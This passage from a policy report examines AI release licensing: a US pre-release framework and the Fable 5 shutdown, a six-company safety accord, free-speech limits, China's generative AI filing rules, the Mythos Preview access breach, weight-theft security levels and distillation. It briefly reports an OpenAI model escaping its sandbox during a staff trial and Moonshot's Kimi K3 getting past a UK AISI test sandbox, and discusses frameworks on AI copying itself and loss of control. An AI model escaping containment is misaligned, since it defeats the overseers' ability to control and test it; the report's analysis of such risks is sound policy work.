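Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the contents, reported that the framework covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their public release. Late submission makes the tests more realistic, because the government examines nearly the same product that customers will get, but it leaves most internal use unexamined. A 30-day review before release would have missed roughly the first five of GPT-4's six months of in-house use.

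Axios also reported limits on employees' access during the review. If these limits apply to the developer's staff, the framework briefly restricts internal use. But they may apply to government staff, since the June order called for protection against insiders while agencies hold a model.

In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to join, and that collecting sensitive details about models in government systems could attract attackers. Participation depends on companies knowing the rules. In September, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still had no clear definition of a covered model, and that the framework had no standard for reporting incidents to the public.

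Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued for the text of the rules. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) supports rigorous testing of frontier models but objects to rules that nobody outside the process can read. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the official index, which lists a seven-page framework and 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a model.

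Some secrecy is reasonable. A published test of hacking ability could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, and customer lists may be commercially sensitive. Neither reason obviously justifies hiding the procedure, including who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it.

### Commitments on auditors and internal controls

In late September six companies signed a separate accord with the president. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. On 3 December the White House and the companies, which are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed on dates. A Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the details:

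- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for checking that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. An independent committee of its board should also have met to review compliance, though the companies promise only to "aim" for that.

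These commitments could cover companies' internal use of their models, which a review just before release mostly misses. They are closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea of regulating the whole company than to licensing a model. But they do not let the government stop a release or a training run. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Until it does, a company that misses a deadline mainly risks embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

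### What the shutdown controlled

Supporters of regulating release can point to how quickly the June order worked. Anthropic removed a product used by hundreds of millions of people on the evening it received the letter. Nobody had to search a data centre or track down copies, because customers used both models through online services. If Anthropic had published the weights, the order would not have stopped anyone from running copies they had already downloaded.

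The order supports a power to recall models better than it supports requiring approval before release. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a technique that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. A licensing body with those results could well have approved the model, and would then have received the Amazon report within three days of the release. Drug law contains both powers, but it also gives a drug company the right to a hearing after an emergency suspension, which the letter did not give Anthropic.

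| | Drug approval | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government acts | Before sale | Three days after release | Before broad release |
| Legal basis | A law written for drugs | Export law, in a disputed reading | The company's consent |
| Standard | Safety and effectiveness, set out in law | None published | None published |
| Time limit | 180 days to approve or offer a hearing | None; controls lasted 18 days | None; clearance took 12 days |
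| Challenge | Hearing and appeal to a court | A customer sued | No formal order to challenge |

The trained model still existed during the shutdown. Staff who were US nationals or permanent residents could lawfully use it, and a thief could have copied its weights. The April breach of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, had already shown that limiting a model to selected users does not keep everyone else out. The letter also did not limit Anthropic's work on its next model.

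A development restriction could have covered these dangers, but it would have been a clumsy answer to the problem in Amazon's report, which was about how a public product handled certain requests. Anthropic fixed that problem in under three weeks with a better classifier. Preventing the model's training would also have kept it from the people who defend hospitals and power grids.

The shutdown harmed cyber defenders, who made up most of Mythos 5's users and lost the model for two weeks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. If Anthropic's comparison with other models is accurate, attackers lost almost nothing over the same period.

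### Licensing without a statute

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the summer's actions together amount to licensing, although no single one does. Officials decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In Conner's view, the Anthropic order made every later request an implicit threat. OpenAI could refuse to delay GPT-5.6, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government.

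Conner objects to the secrecy and the lack of a law, not to the government restricting a dangerous model, and grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Conner writes that under the present system, officials could give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, refuse it to the other party's, and tell nobody.

The White House says that it does not license models. The June order disclaims any licensing requirement, and officials consistently call the framework voluntary. This position is formally defensible, because the disclaimer applies only to one section of the order, Lutnick relied on older export laws, and no known law required OpenAI to wait. But it is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement that the government had worked to "approve" Fable 5, or with the withheld messages that clear named partners for early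 access.

Fable 5's return to the market comes close to what Carpenter and Ezell call approval regulation, because Anthropic changed its safeguards, CAISI tested them, and Commerce then lifted its control. The GPT-5.6 case fits that description only if OpenAI could not realistically have refused, and the evidence for that is circumstantial.

Critics on the right share much of Conner's view. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute opposes requiring approval for AI the way it is required for drugs, but considers the informal version worse, because a formal regulator has to base its decisions on technical grounds, explain them publicly and allow appeals. Cato expects officials to retaliate against companies that do not take part voluntarily.

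Anthropic's history with the administration makes the fear of retaliation credible. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February and wanted to label it a risk to military supply chains. The dispute does not prove that Commerce acted out of hostility. Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, and they lifted the controls within 18 days and also asked OpenAI to hold back a model. But because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria, outsiders have no good way to rule out retaliation.

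Anthropic itself said on the day of the shutdown that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner and Cato also call on Congress to legislate. Cato wants rules confined to significant risks, while Conner would allow temporary restrictions with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill, would go further and require approval before release.

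A law with more safeguards could be almost as fast in an emergency. It could let officials suspend access to a hosted model immediately but require them to give reasons within a few days and defend the decision before a judge soon afterwards. The June letter was fast but included none of these protections.

### Free speech and the two policies

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. This could be a serious obstacle to licensing open-weight models, because developers release them by publishing files. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

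The closest precedents concern computer code. In 1999 a federal appeals court sided with Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption source code without an export licence. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule again. In 2001 a different appeals court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, accepted that code can be speech. It still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

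Weights resemble the DVD program more than Bernstein's code, because hardly anyone reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks, and the government is concerned with what the numbers enable a computer to do. But scientists also publish weights so that others can study them, and language models produce text. Even if courts treat a licence as a rule about function, the government would have to show that the licence serves an important purpose and burdens no more speech than necessary. A licence limited to models with proven hacking abilities would be much more likely to meet that test than one covering every large model.

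In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that licensed films, the Supreme Court held that a censor must promptly go to court and prove its case there, and that any ban in the meantime must be brief. If courts applied this rule to model weights, an open-ended order like the June letter would fail, and a 180-day wait, as in drug law, would be hard to defend.

Hosted models raise a somewhat different issue, because the company supplies a continuing service and keeps the weights. Legion LegalTech nevertheless argues in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Customers could also argue that they have a right to receive the answers.

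Rules on training would probably face a weaker challenge. A company training a model has not yet published anything, and a limit on training compute applies regardless of what the model will later output. Requirements to protect weights from theft or to notify the government of a large training run look even more like ordinary business regulation.

Restrictions on development are not immune to First Amendment challenges, though. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so a government can violate press freedom by burdening the materials of publishing. A developer could argue that training is also a step in producing speech. That argument would be much stronger if officials approved training runs based on a model's likely political opinions. Conner fears that officials could secretly attach demands about content when they permit a model's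 release. Officials who approve training could do the same earlier, before the public knew the model existed.

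## China's registration of AI services before public launch

Unlike the United States, China has published rules for checking generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) before the public uses it, and no other country has run such a system for as long. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* with six other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023.

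### Who must file

Article 17 covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could sway opinion or help people organise. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. A company counts as a provider whether it runs its own chatbot or sells access to its model through a programming interface.

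Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing", in which a provider files its algorithms with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its generative AI service with the CAC's provincial office. The central office publishes the completed filings. A company whose product only calls a model that someone else has filed goes through a lighter procedure, called registration, with the local office. A live product must prominently display the name and filing number of the model it uses.

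The Measures describe registration as a filing, not a licence. Article 17 sets no criteria for refusal and no deadline for a decision. In practice, registration works much like a release licence, because companies wait for it to be completed before launching. Tate (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* that Apple got clearance for its AI features in July 2026, with Alibaba and Baidu as its Chinese partners.

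A provider that breaks the rules faces penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can issue a warning or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC can ask other agencies to take "technical measures" against a foreign service that breaks the rules, which would include blocking it.

Many products seem to have reached the market without meeting the rules. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that the first stage of a 2026 enforcement campaign dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products. That is over six times the number of services and applications on the register at the end of October. The comparison is rough because a product can break rules other than registration, such as those on illegal content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations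 in China* (2026) attributes the year's stricter enforcement mainly to rules on labelling AI-generated content and to new rules for particular sectors.

### The security assessment

The detailed tests are in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks and sets minimum sizes and pass marks for each test:

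| Test | Minimum question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) by hand, and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |
| Model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
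| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, which they update weekly, and update the question banks monthly. Before collecting training data from a source, they must check a sample, and they may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". They must assess the model again after an important update, which partly addresses the problem of products that keep changing after approval.

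The last test in the table prevents a model from passing by refusing everything. The US government had no such measure when it pressed Anthropic to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards, and the new classifier blocked more harmless requests. But the Chinese test covers a narrow set of subjects, including the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so it would not show whether a model had become useless for repairing insecure software.

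Providers do much of the testing themselves. The earlier *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, required them to submit an assessment report when they filed. Providers may also hire outside assessors, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on 央广网, the website of China's national radio, a researcher at a state institute describes a system that combines self-assessment, outside verification and spot checks by regulators.

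The standard also recommends that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and then test it again. This is sensible engineering, but if a company trains the model on the same questions later used to score it, a high score is weak evidence of how the model will respond to new ones.

Another weakness is that the pass marks are averages over all risks. Suppose that one danger accounts for 50 of the 2,000 questions, which is the minimum for the risks that the standard tests most heavily. A model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 but to no others would score 97.5% and pass easily. The refusal test requires at least 20 questions on each of 17 risks, and a model could fail all 20 on one risk and still pass, because 20 out of 500 is 4% and the test permits 5% of failures. An average may be good enough for offensive language, where one bad answer does limited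 damage, but it is a poor way to screen for help with biological weapons.

### Numbers, delays and refusals

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered another 955 applications that use filed models. These are the latest official figures, from 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a CAC notice of 20 November. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Filings therefore rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026.

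These are counts of services, most of which are far from the frontier. The recent additions include models that run on phones and one service that imitates human companionship.

There is little evidence on how much registration delays launches. In February 2026, Beijing officials announced that one-on-one guidance for applicants had cut the city's average filing time from four months to two (gmt8press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Two months is still twice the 30-day maximum for early access under the voluntary American framework.

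Apple waited far longer, receiving approval in China about 21 months after its AI features became available in the United States in October 2024. Regulators may not have caused all of that delay, since Apple also had to arrange local partners. EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) reports that Apple planned its first consumer release in China for December, five months after the July clearance.

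The CAC's notice does not include the number of applications, refusals or withdrawals, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the regulator refuses a service. A low refusal rate could mean that companies prepare well, that officials coach them until they pass, or that the tests are easy. Beijing's guidance scheme makes coaching plausible. Coaching probably improves compliance, but an office that advertises how many models it has helped to pass has less reason to look for grounds to refuse one.

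The figures show that a government can check hundreds of services a year while its AI industry grows quickly. AsiaOne describes China and the United States as the two main forces in frontier AI. We don't know what the industry would have produced without the filing system, because nobody counts the services that companies delayed or abandoned. The figures also don't show that restricting development would be no more of a burden, since the Measures do not apply to most development.

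### The exemption for research and internal use

Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that "research, develop, and use" generative AI without offering it to the public there. Other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity still apply to them.

| Situation | Must the company file? |
|---|---|
| Public chatbot in mainland China | Yes, if it could influence opinion or help people organise |
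| Public application that calls a filed model | It registers locally |
| Model used only inside its developer | No |
| Service offered only outside mainland China | No |
| Weights published for download | The Measures have no explicit rule |
| Public service in mainland China running on downloaded weights | Yes, on the same condition as a chatbot |

A Chinese developer can train a model of any size and let its staff use it for months without filing. The rules would not have required a Chinese company to get permission for a staff trial like the one in which an OpenAI model got out of its sandbox. The exemption covers "use" as well as research, so it also applies to a company that runs its model to write code or build a successor.

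The filing system still affects how companies train models they intend to launch. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful training data and to get consent for personal information, and the standard limits harmful content in that data. A company that plans no public service can ignore these conditions.

The Measures cover foreign companies that serve people in mainland China, but not Chinese companies that serve only foreign customers. This makes sense if the aim is to control what the Chinese public sees, but less sense for dangers that cross borders. For example, someone in another country could use an unfiled Chinese model to attack a hospital in Shanghai.

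The Measures regulate services that generate content, and model weights generate nothing until someone runs them. On the most natural reading, a developer can publish weights without filing, and anyone who later uses them to run a public service in mainland China becomes the provider. TC260's 2024 document supported this reading by requiring companies that build on another developer's model to use one that had already been filed. The CAC could argue for a broader reading because the definition of a provider includes those who offer services through programming interfaces "and other means", but the developer would still need to be offering a service and not just a file.

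Many developers publish weights and also run a chatbot in China, so the chatbot may go through the tests. But people who download the weights can remove the safeguards that officials examine. This gap matters more in China than it would in the United States because Chinese companies such as Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, publish the weights of many of their best models.

The Measures do not define "the public", so it is unclear whether a company must file a powerful model that it sells only to a few selected businesses. American developers now often release their most capable models this way.

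### Prohibited content and dangerous abilities

Eight of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard are classed as violations of "socialist core values". They cover political offences, such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, as well as terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine risks concern discrimination, and 12 concern business violations, such as infringing copyright, and harm to people's rights, such as defamation or loss of privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive uses such as medical services.

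The tests focus most on the core-values and discrimination groups. They require at least 850 questions on those 17 risks (50 each) and 280 on the other 14 (20 each).

None of the standard's 31 risks is a dangerous ability in itself. A model that explained how to make a bomb might fail for promoting terrorism or violence, but no test measures how much the model could help an attacker. The standard requires providers to check for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and to protect the model from malicious inputs. These measures protect the model from attackers but do not test whether it could break into a computer or resist being shut down.

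TC260's 2024 document had gone slightly further. Without setting a pass mark, it told providers to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to consider whether their systems could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard's requirements chapters and list of risks contain no equivalent clause.

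Chinese guidance on loss of control over AI has developed separately from the filing tests. According to AsiaOne, a framework issued under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 considered the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle.

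TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026, warns that AI is starting to improve itself and may advance faster than people can foresee or control. It keeps the 2025 version's principles for grading risks and adds a framework for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It also makes promoting innovation the first priority and describes its purpose as building consensus on good practice. A company's filing can fail because of the framework only if the regulator turns the relevant parts into tests.

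Other revisions in 2026 moved in several directions:

- In April five government departments issued rules for AI that imitates human personality. gmt8press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) describes safety duties from deployment through upgrades to shutdown.
- In May the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on agents. Developers are to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users are to keep the final say over an agent's decisions.
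- In July the authorities began building a national safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, names data leaks and false answers among its concerns.

Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, acknowledged in September that regular professional testing was still lacking for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. These are basic security checks, and the 2025 standard already requires companies to look for backdoors. Wang's remark suggests that the rules require more than can yet be verified.

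### Censorship tool or foundation for safety tests

One reason to see the system mainly as censorship is that the duty to file depends on a service's influence on the public, not on what its model can do. A specialised model for designing proteins might never influence public opinion, even if it were useful to someone making a weapon. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a draft standard on training data, notes that the draft's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The Measures' list of obligations also begins with the duty to avoid politically forbidden content.

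China's rules mainly control political content, but they also protect personal data, require a way for users to complain, and limit paid services for children. Many democratic governments have similar aims. Still, a developer could meet all of these requirements with a model that was very good at hacking.

The more hopeful reading is that regulators could use the existing system to ask different questions from the ones they ask now. China already keeps a list of providers, requires evidence before launch and repeat assessments after major updates, and can suspend a service. Under Article 19, officials can also require a provider to explain its training data and algorithms and to give technical help with an inspection. A regulator could use these powers to demand, for example, that a model attempt to break into a set of test computers before the public gets access.

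Adding such tests would require more than new entries in the question bank. Each severe danger would need its own pass mark, so that good results on other tests could not offset a failure. The filing requirement would have to depend on a model's abilities as well as its audience. Testers would also have to watch models carry out long tasks, because an agent can answer single questions acceptably and then misbehave over several hours. In August 2026, according to AsiaOne, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox that Britain's AI Security Institute was using to test it, which is behaviour that single questions would not reveal.

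Staffing would limit how many AI services regulators could test intensively. The CAC completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, more than two a day, whereas outside testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 alone. Regulators could use the governance framework's risk-grading principles to choose a handful of frontier models for intensive tests and leave other services, such as shopping assistants, under the present system.

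China's record so far provides almost no evidence on whether a release licence can prevent a catastrophe, because the filing tests do not measure the abilities that would make serious harm possible. Even if none of the 1,245 services ever caused such harm, there would be little reason to credit the tests. A serious accident involving a filed model would be equally weak evidence against licences that did test for those abilities.

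China may extend its rules to AI development. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a November summary of press reports, describes planned standards meant partly to stop AI from escaping human control, along with legislation covering data, computing power and algorithms. The reports gave no timetable. If the CAC only adds the standards to the filing process, they still won't cover models that companies don't release to the public. To cover those models, the government would have to narrow the exemption in Article 2 or write a separate law on development.

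## The Mythos breach, stolen weights and copied models

A release licence can limit who uses a model only if the developer controls access to it. Anthropic seems to have lost part of that control in April 2026, on the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

### The April 2026 breach

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and withheld it from the public because of its skill at hacking. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, it had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had working attack code by morning.

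Anthropic gave about a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and around 40 other organisations access to Mythos so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. In a later post about the programme, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong enough for general release.

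On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. They got in through a contractor's systems, using one member's legitimate access and information leaked from another company. The access lasted at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the group still had access when Bloomberg published, and press reports give no end date.

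The group apparently did nothing harmful. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the members built simple websites and could also reach several other unreleased Anthropic models. They avoided questions about hacking partly so that Anthropic would not notice them, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. If that is true, they limited what they did because Anthropic might be monitoring them, even though its access controls had failed. But this account comes from someone involved, and the screenshots and live demonstration that Bloomberg received are good evidence that the group had access but weaker evidence of how they used it.

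Anthropic did not confirm that the unauthorised access took place. It told CBS News that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had detected no breach beyond those systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

David Lindner, head of information security at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have got in. That is a guess, but a state agency could presumably have done what a group of hobbyists did.

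The chance of a leak rises with the number of people who have access. Suppose each authorised person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance of at least one leak is then about 18% a year with 2,000 people and about 55% with 8,000. In June Anthropic added 150 organisations, for a total of about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included power companies and healthcare providers, which have good reason to want the model, but helping them defend themselves meant trusting more people with it.

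A licensing body might well have approved this release, since it served defenders and excluded the public. Licensing might also have increased the risk of a breach through outside testers. One member of the group had legitimate access for evaluating Anthropic's models, and a licence that requires outside testing would give more people that kind of access. A regulator could reduce the risk by having testers work on the developer's premises, on machines the developer controls.

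Models can also get out without an intruder. Holmes and Drew reported in *New Security Breaches at Anthropic and OpenAI Proved Mark Zuckerberg Right* that, hours after Anthropic said it was investigating the breach, OpenAI accidentally made several of its unreleased models available in its coding app, Codex.

### Access, weights and copies

The people in the forum could use Mythos Preview, but nothing in the reports suggests they obtained its weights. The difference greatly affects what a developer or government can do afterwards.

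| What leaks | What the recipient gets | What else the recipient needs | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Answers, while the access lasts | Very little | It can cut off access |
| Weights | The whole model, with no monitoring | Chips to run it and knowledge of its design | No |
| Enough answers for distillation | A partial copy of the model's abilities | Another model to train, and chips | It can stop supplying answers but cannot withdraw the copy |

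Cutting off hosted access, as Anthropic did for all users of Mythos 5 in June, does not take back what users have already learned. Someone who had used Mythos Preview to find a flaw in a hospital's software would still know about the flaw after losing access.

Someone with a model's weights can use the model indefinitely. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) puts the reported cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), so a thief avoids nearly all of the expense. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and classifiers, and can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could then distribute the unrestricted version widely.

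### How well developers protect weights

The best-known leak of weights involved Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the files on a public forum, and Meta could not recall the copies. In January 2024 the chief executive of the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of Mistral's models. RAND counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of a leading model.

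In both cases the weights leaked through people the developer or its customer had trusted. Neither leak led to a known disaster, but those models were far weaker than today's, so the two cases are weak evidence of what a thief could do with a model like Mythos Preview.

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels, according to which attackers a system can probably stop:

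| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

RAND identified 38 ways to try to steal model weights, ranging from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another, because a thief can steal a forgotten backup copy however good the main defences are. At SL3, a company has to limit who can access the weights, require those people to use software that hinders copying, and maintain two independent layers of defence. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

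The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed deeply about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside assessment, estimated that leading developers were broadly at SL3 in 2026. SL3 would protect them against criminals and insiders but not against well-resourced states. The April breach is a reason to doubt that their security reaches even SL3 where contractors are involved, although the intruders gained access to a service and not to the weights.

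The developers' security plans have also varied. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a comparison of company policies, found that only Anthropic aimed to stop theft by states, and that Anthropic had published no convincing plan to do so. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL4 at most, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI intended to write its standard later.

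A group of security specialists is now trying to make SL5 achievable. In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. They want developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

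In their design, a developer trains and uses its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. The weights are kept in separate enclaves, which run only software the company has tested and signed. Two people have to approve critical operations. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so a thief who gets past every other defense still needs a long time to copy the weights out.

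This last measure is attractive because frontier models are so large. Copying a one-terabyte model out over a connection of one gigabyte per second would take about 17 minutes. At one megabyte per second it would take more than 11 days, during which the company might notice. (These speeds are illustrative and don't come from the draft.) RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to ordinary work.

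SL5 would burden developers. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. SL5 would also be hard to combine with selling access to the model. A hosted service needs a connection to its customers, and RAND did not think that a company could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with standard products and methods.

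Theft of research poses a related problem. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods that make AI systems better. It finds that companies generally can't protect these methods as they would a single file, because they are spread across source code, documents and people's memories. Some can be passed on in a short conversation. A rival who obtains them still needs chips and data, but may need much less of both.

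### Copying through distillation

Someone can copy a model through distillation by collecting its answers, without breaking in. RAND lists distillation among the ways to steal a model, and Thiergart and colleagues want to guard a sensitive model's outputs against it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges and attributed roughly 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee that month.

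Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily produce. This helps explain why developers find this kind of copying hard to stop without inconveniencing real users.

The figures measure how much the companies took, not how much their models gained from it. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the results. Only the accused companies could easily do that. The accusers also have a commercial interest in presenting their rivals' progress as theft.

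A rough calculation suggests that copying answers could help improve a model but would not be enough to build one from scratch. If each answer had 1,000 words, 16 million answers would contain 16 billion words, which is a lot for post-training but very little compared with the trillions used in pre-training. The copier would still need a capable model of its own to start from. The experiments in which about 1,000 examples produced impressive results also began with capable models, so the examples may have drawn out abilities the models largely had already.

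Training a model on another model's answers can transfer a style of reasoning or a way of approaching a programming task, but not rare knowledge that never comes up in the answers. Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives a copier less to learn from. The copy may also lack the original's refusals, since someone collecting answers has little use for refusals.

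A release licence addresses distillation better than other kinds of leak, because refusing a licence denies copiers an easy source of the model's answers. A limited release gives them fewer answers than a public one, though a dishonest partner or an intruder could still collect some. A development restriction would prevent copying by stopping the model from being trained, but it would also prevent any other use the model might have had.

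### The chance of theft after a refusal

Refusing a licence does much less to prevent the theft of weights. Suppose that a finished model has a 1% chance of being stolen in any month. Its chance of avoiding theft for twelve months is 0.99^12, or about 89%, so the chance of theft is about 11% within a year and about 21% within two. The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure and successful thieves seldom reveal themselves.

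Nothing in this sum depends on whether a regulator has approved the model. A refused model is still on the developer's disks. Other decisions do change the result:

| Decision | Monthly chance of theft | Months at risk in the year | Chance of theft within the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator refuses release and the developer changes nothing else | 1% | 12 | 11.4% |
| The developer keeps fewer copies and gives fewer people access | 0.5% | 12 | 5.8% |
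| The developer greatly strengthens its security | 0.2% | 12 | 2.4% |
| The developer deletes every copy after three months | 1% | 3 | 3.0% |
| The developer never trains the model | None | 0 | 0% |

The reductions in the second and third rows are also assumptions. Deletion has to include backups and partly trained versions, and it comes too late if the weights have already been stolen.

A refusal could lower the monthly chance indirectly. A company that cannot sell a model does not need to put its weights on thousands of machines that serve customers, and could move them to an isolated network. But it has little reason to isolate them if it wants to use the model itself. Anthropic reported in a risk assessment that its staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, although the public could not use the model. Delaney and colleagues think internal models are probably no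 easier to steal than released ones, which suggests that a refusal alone would make only a modest difference.

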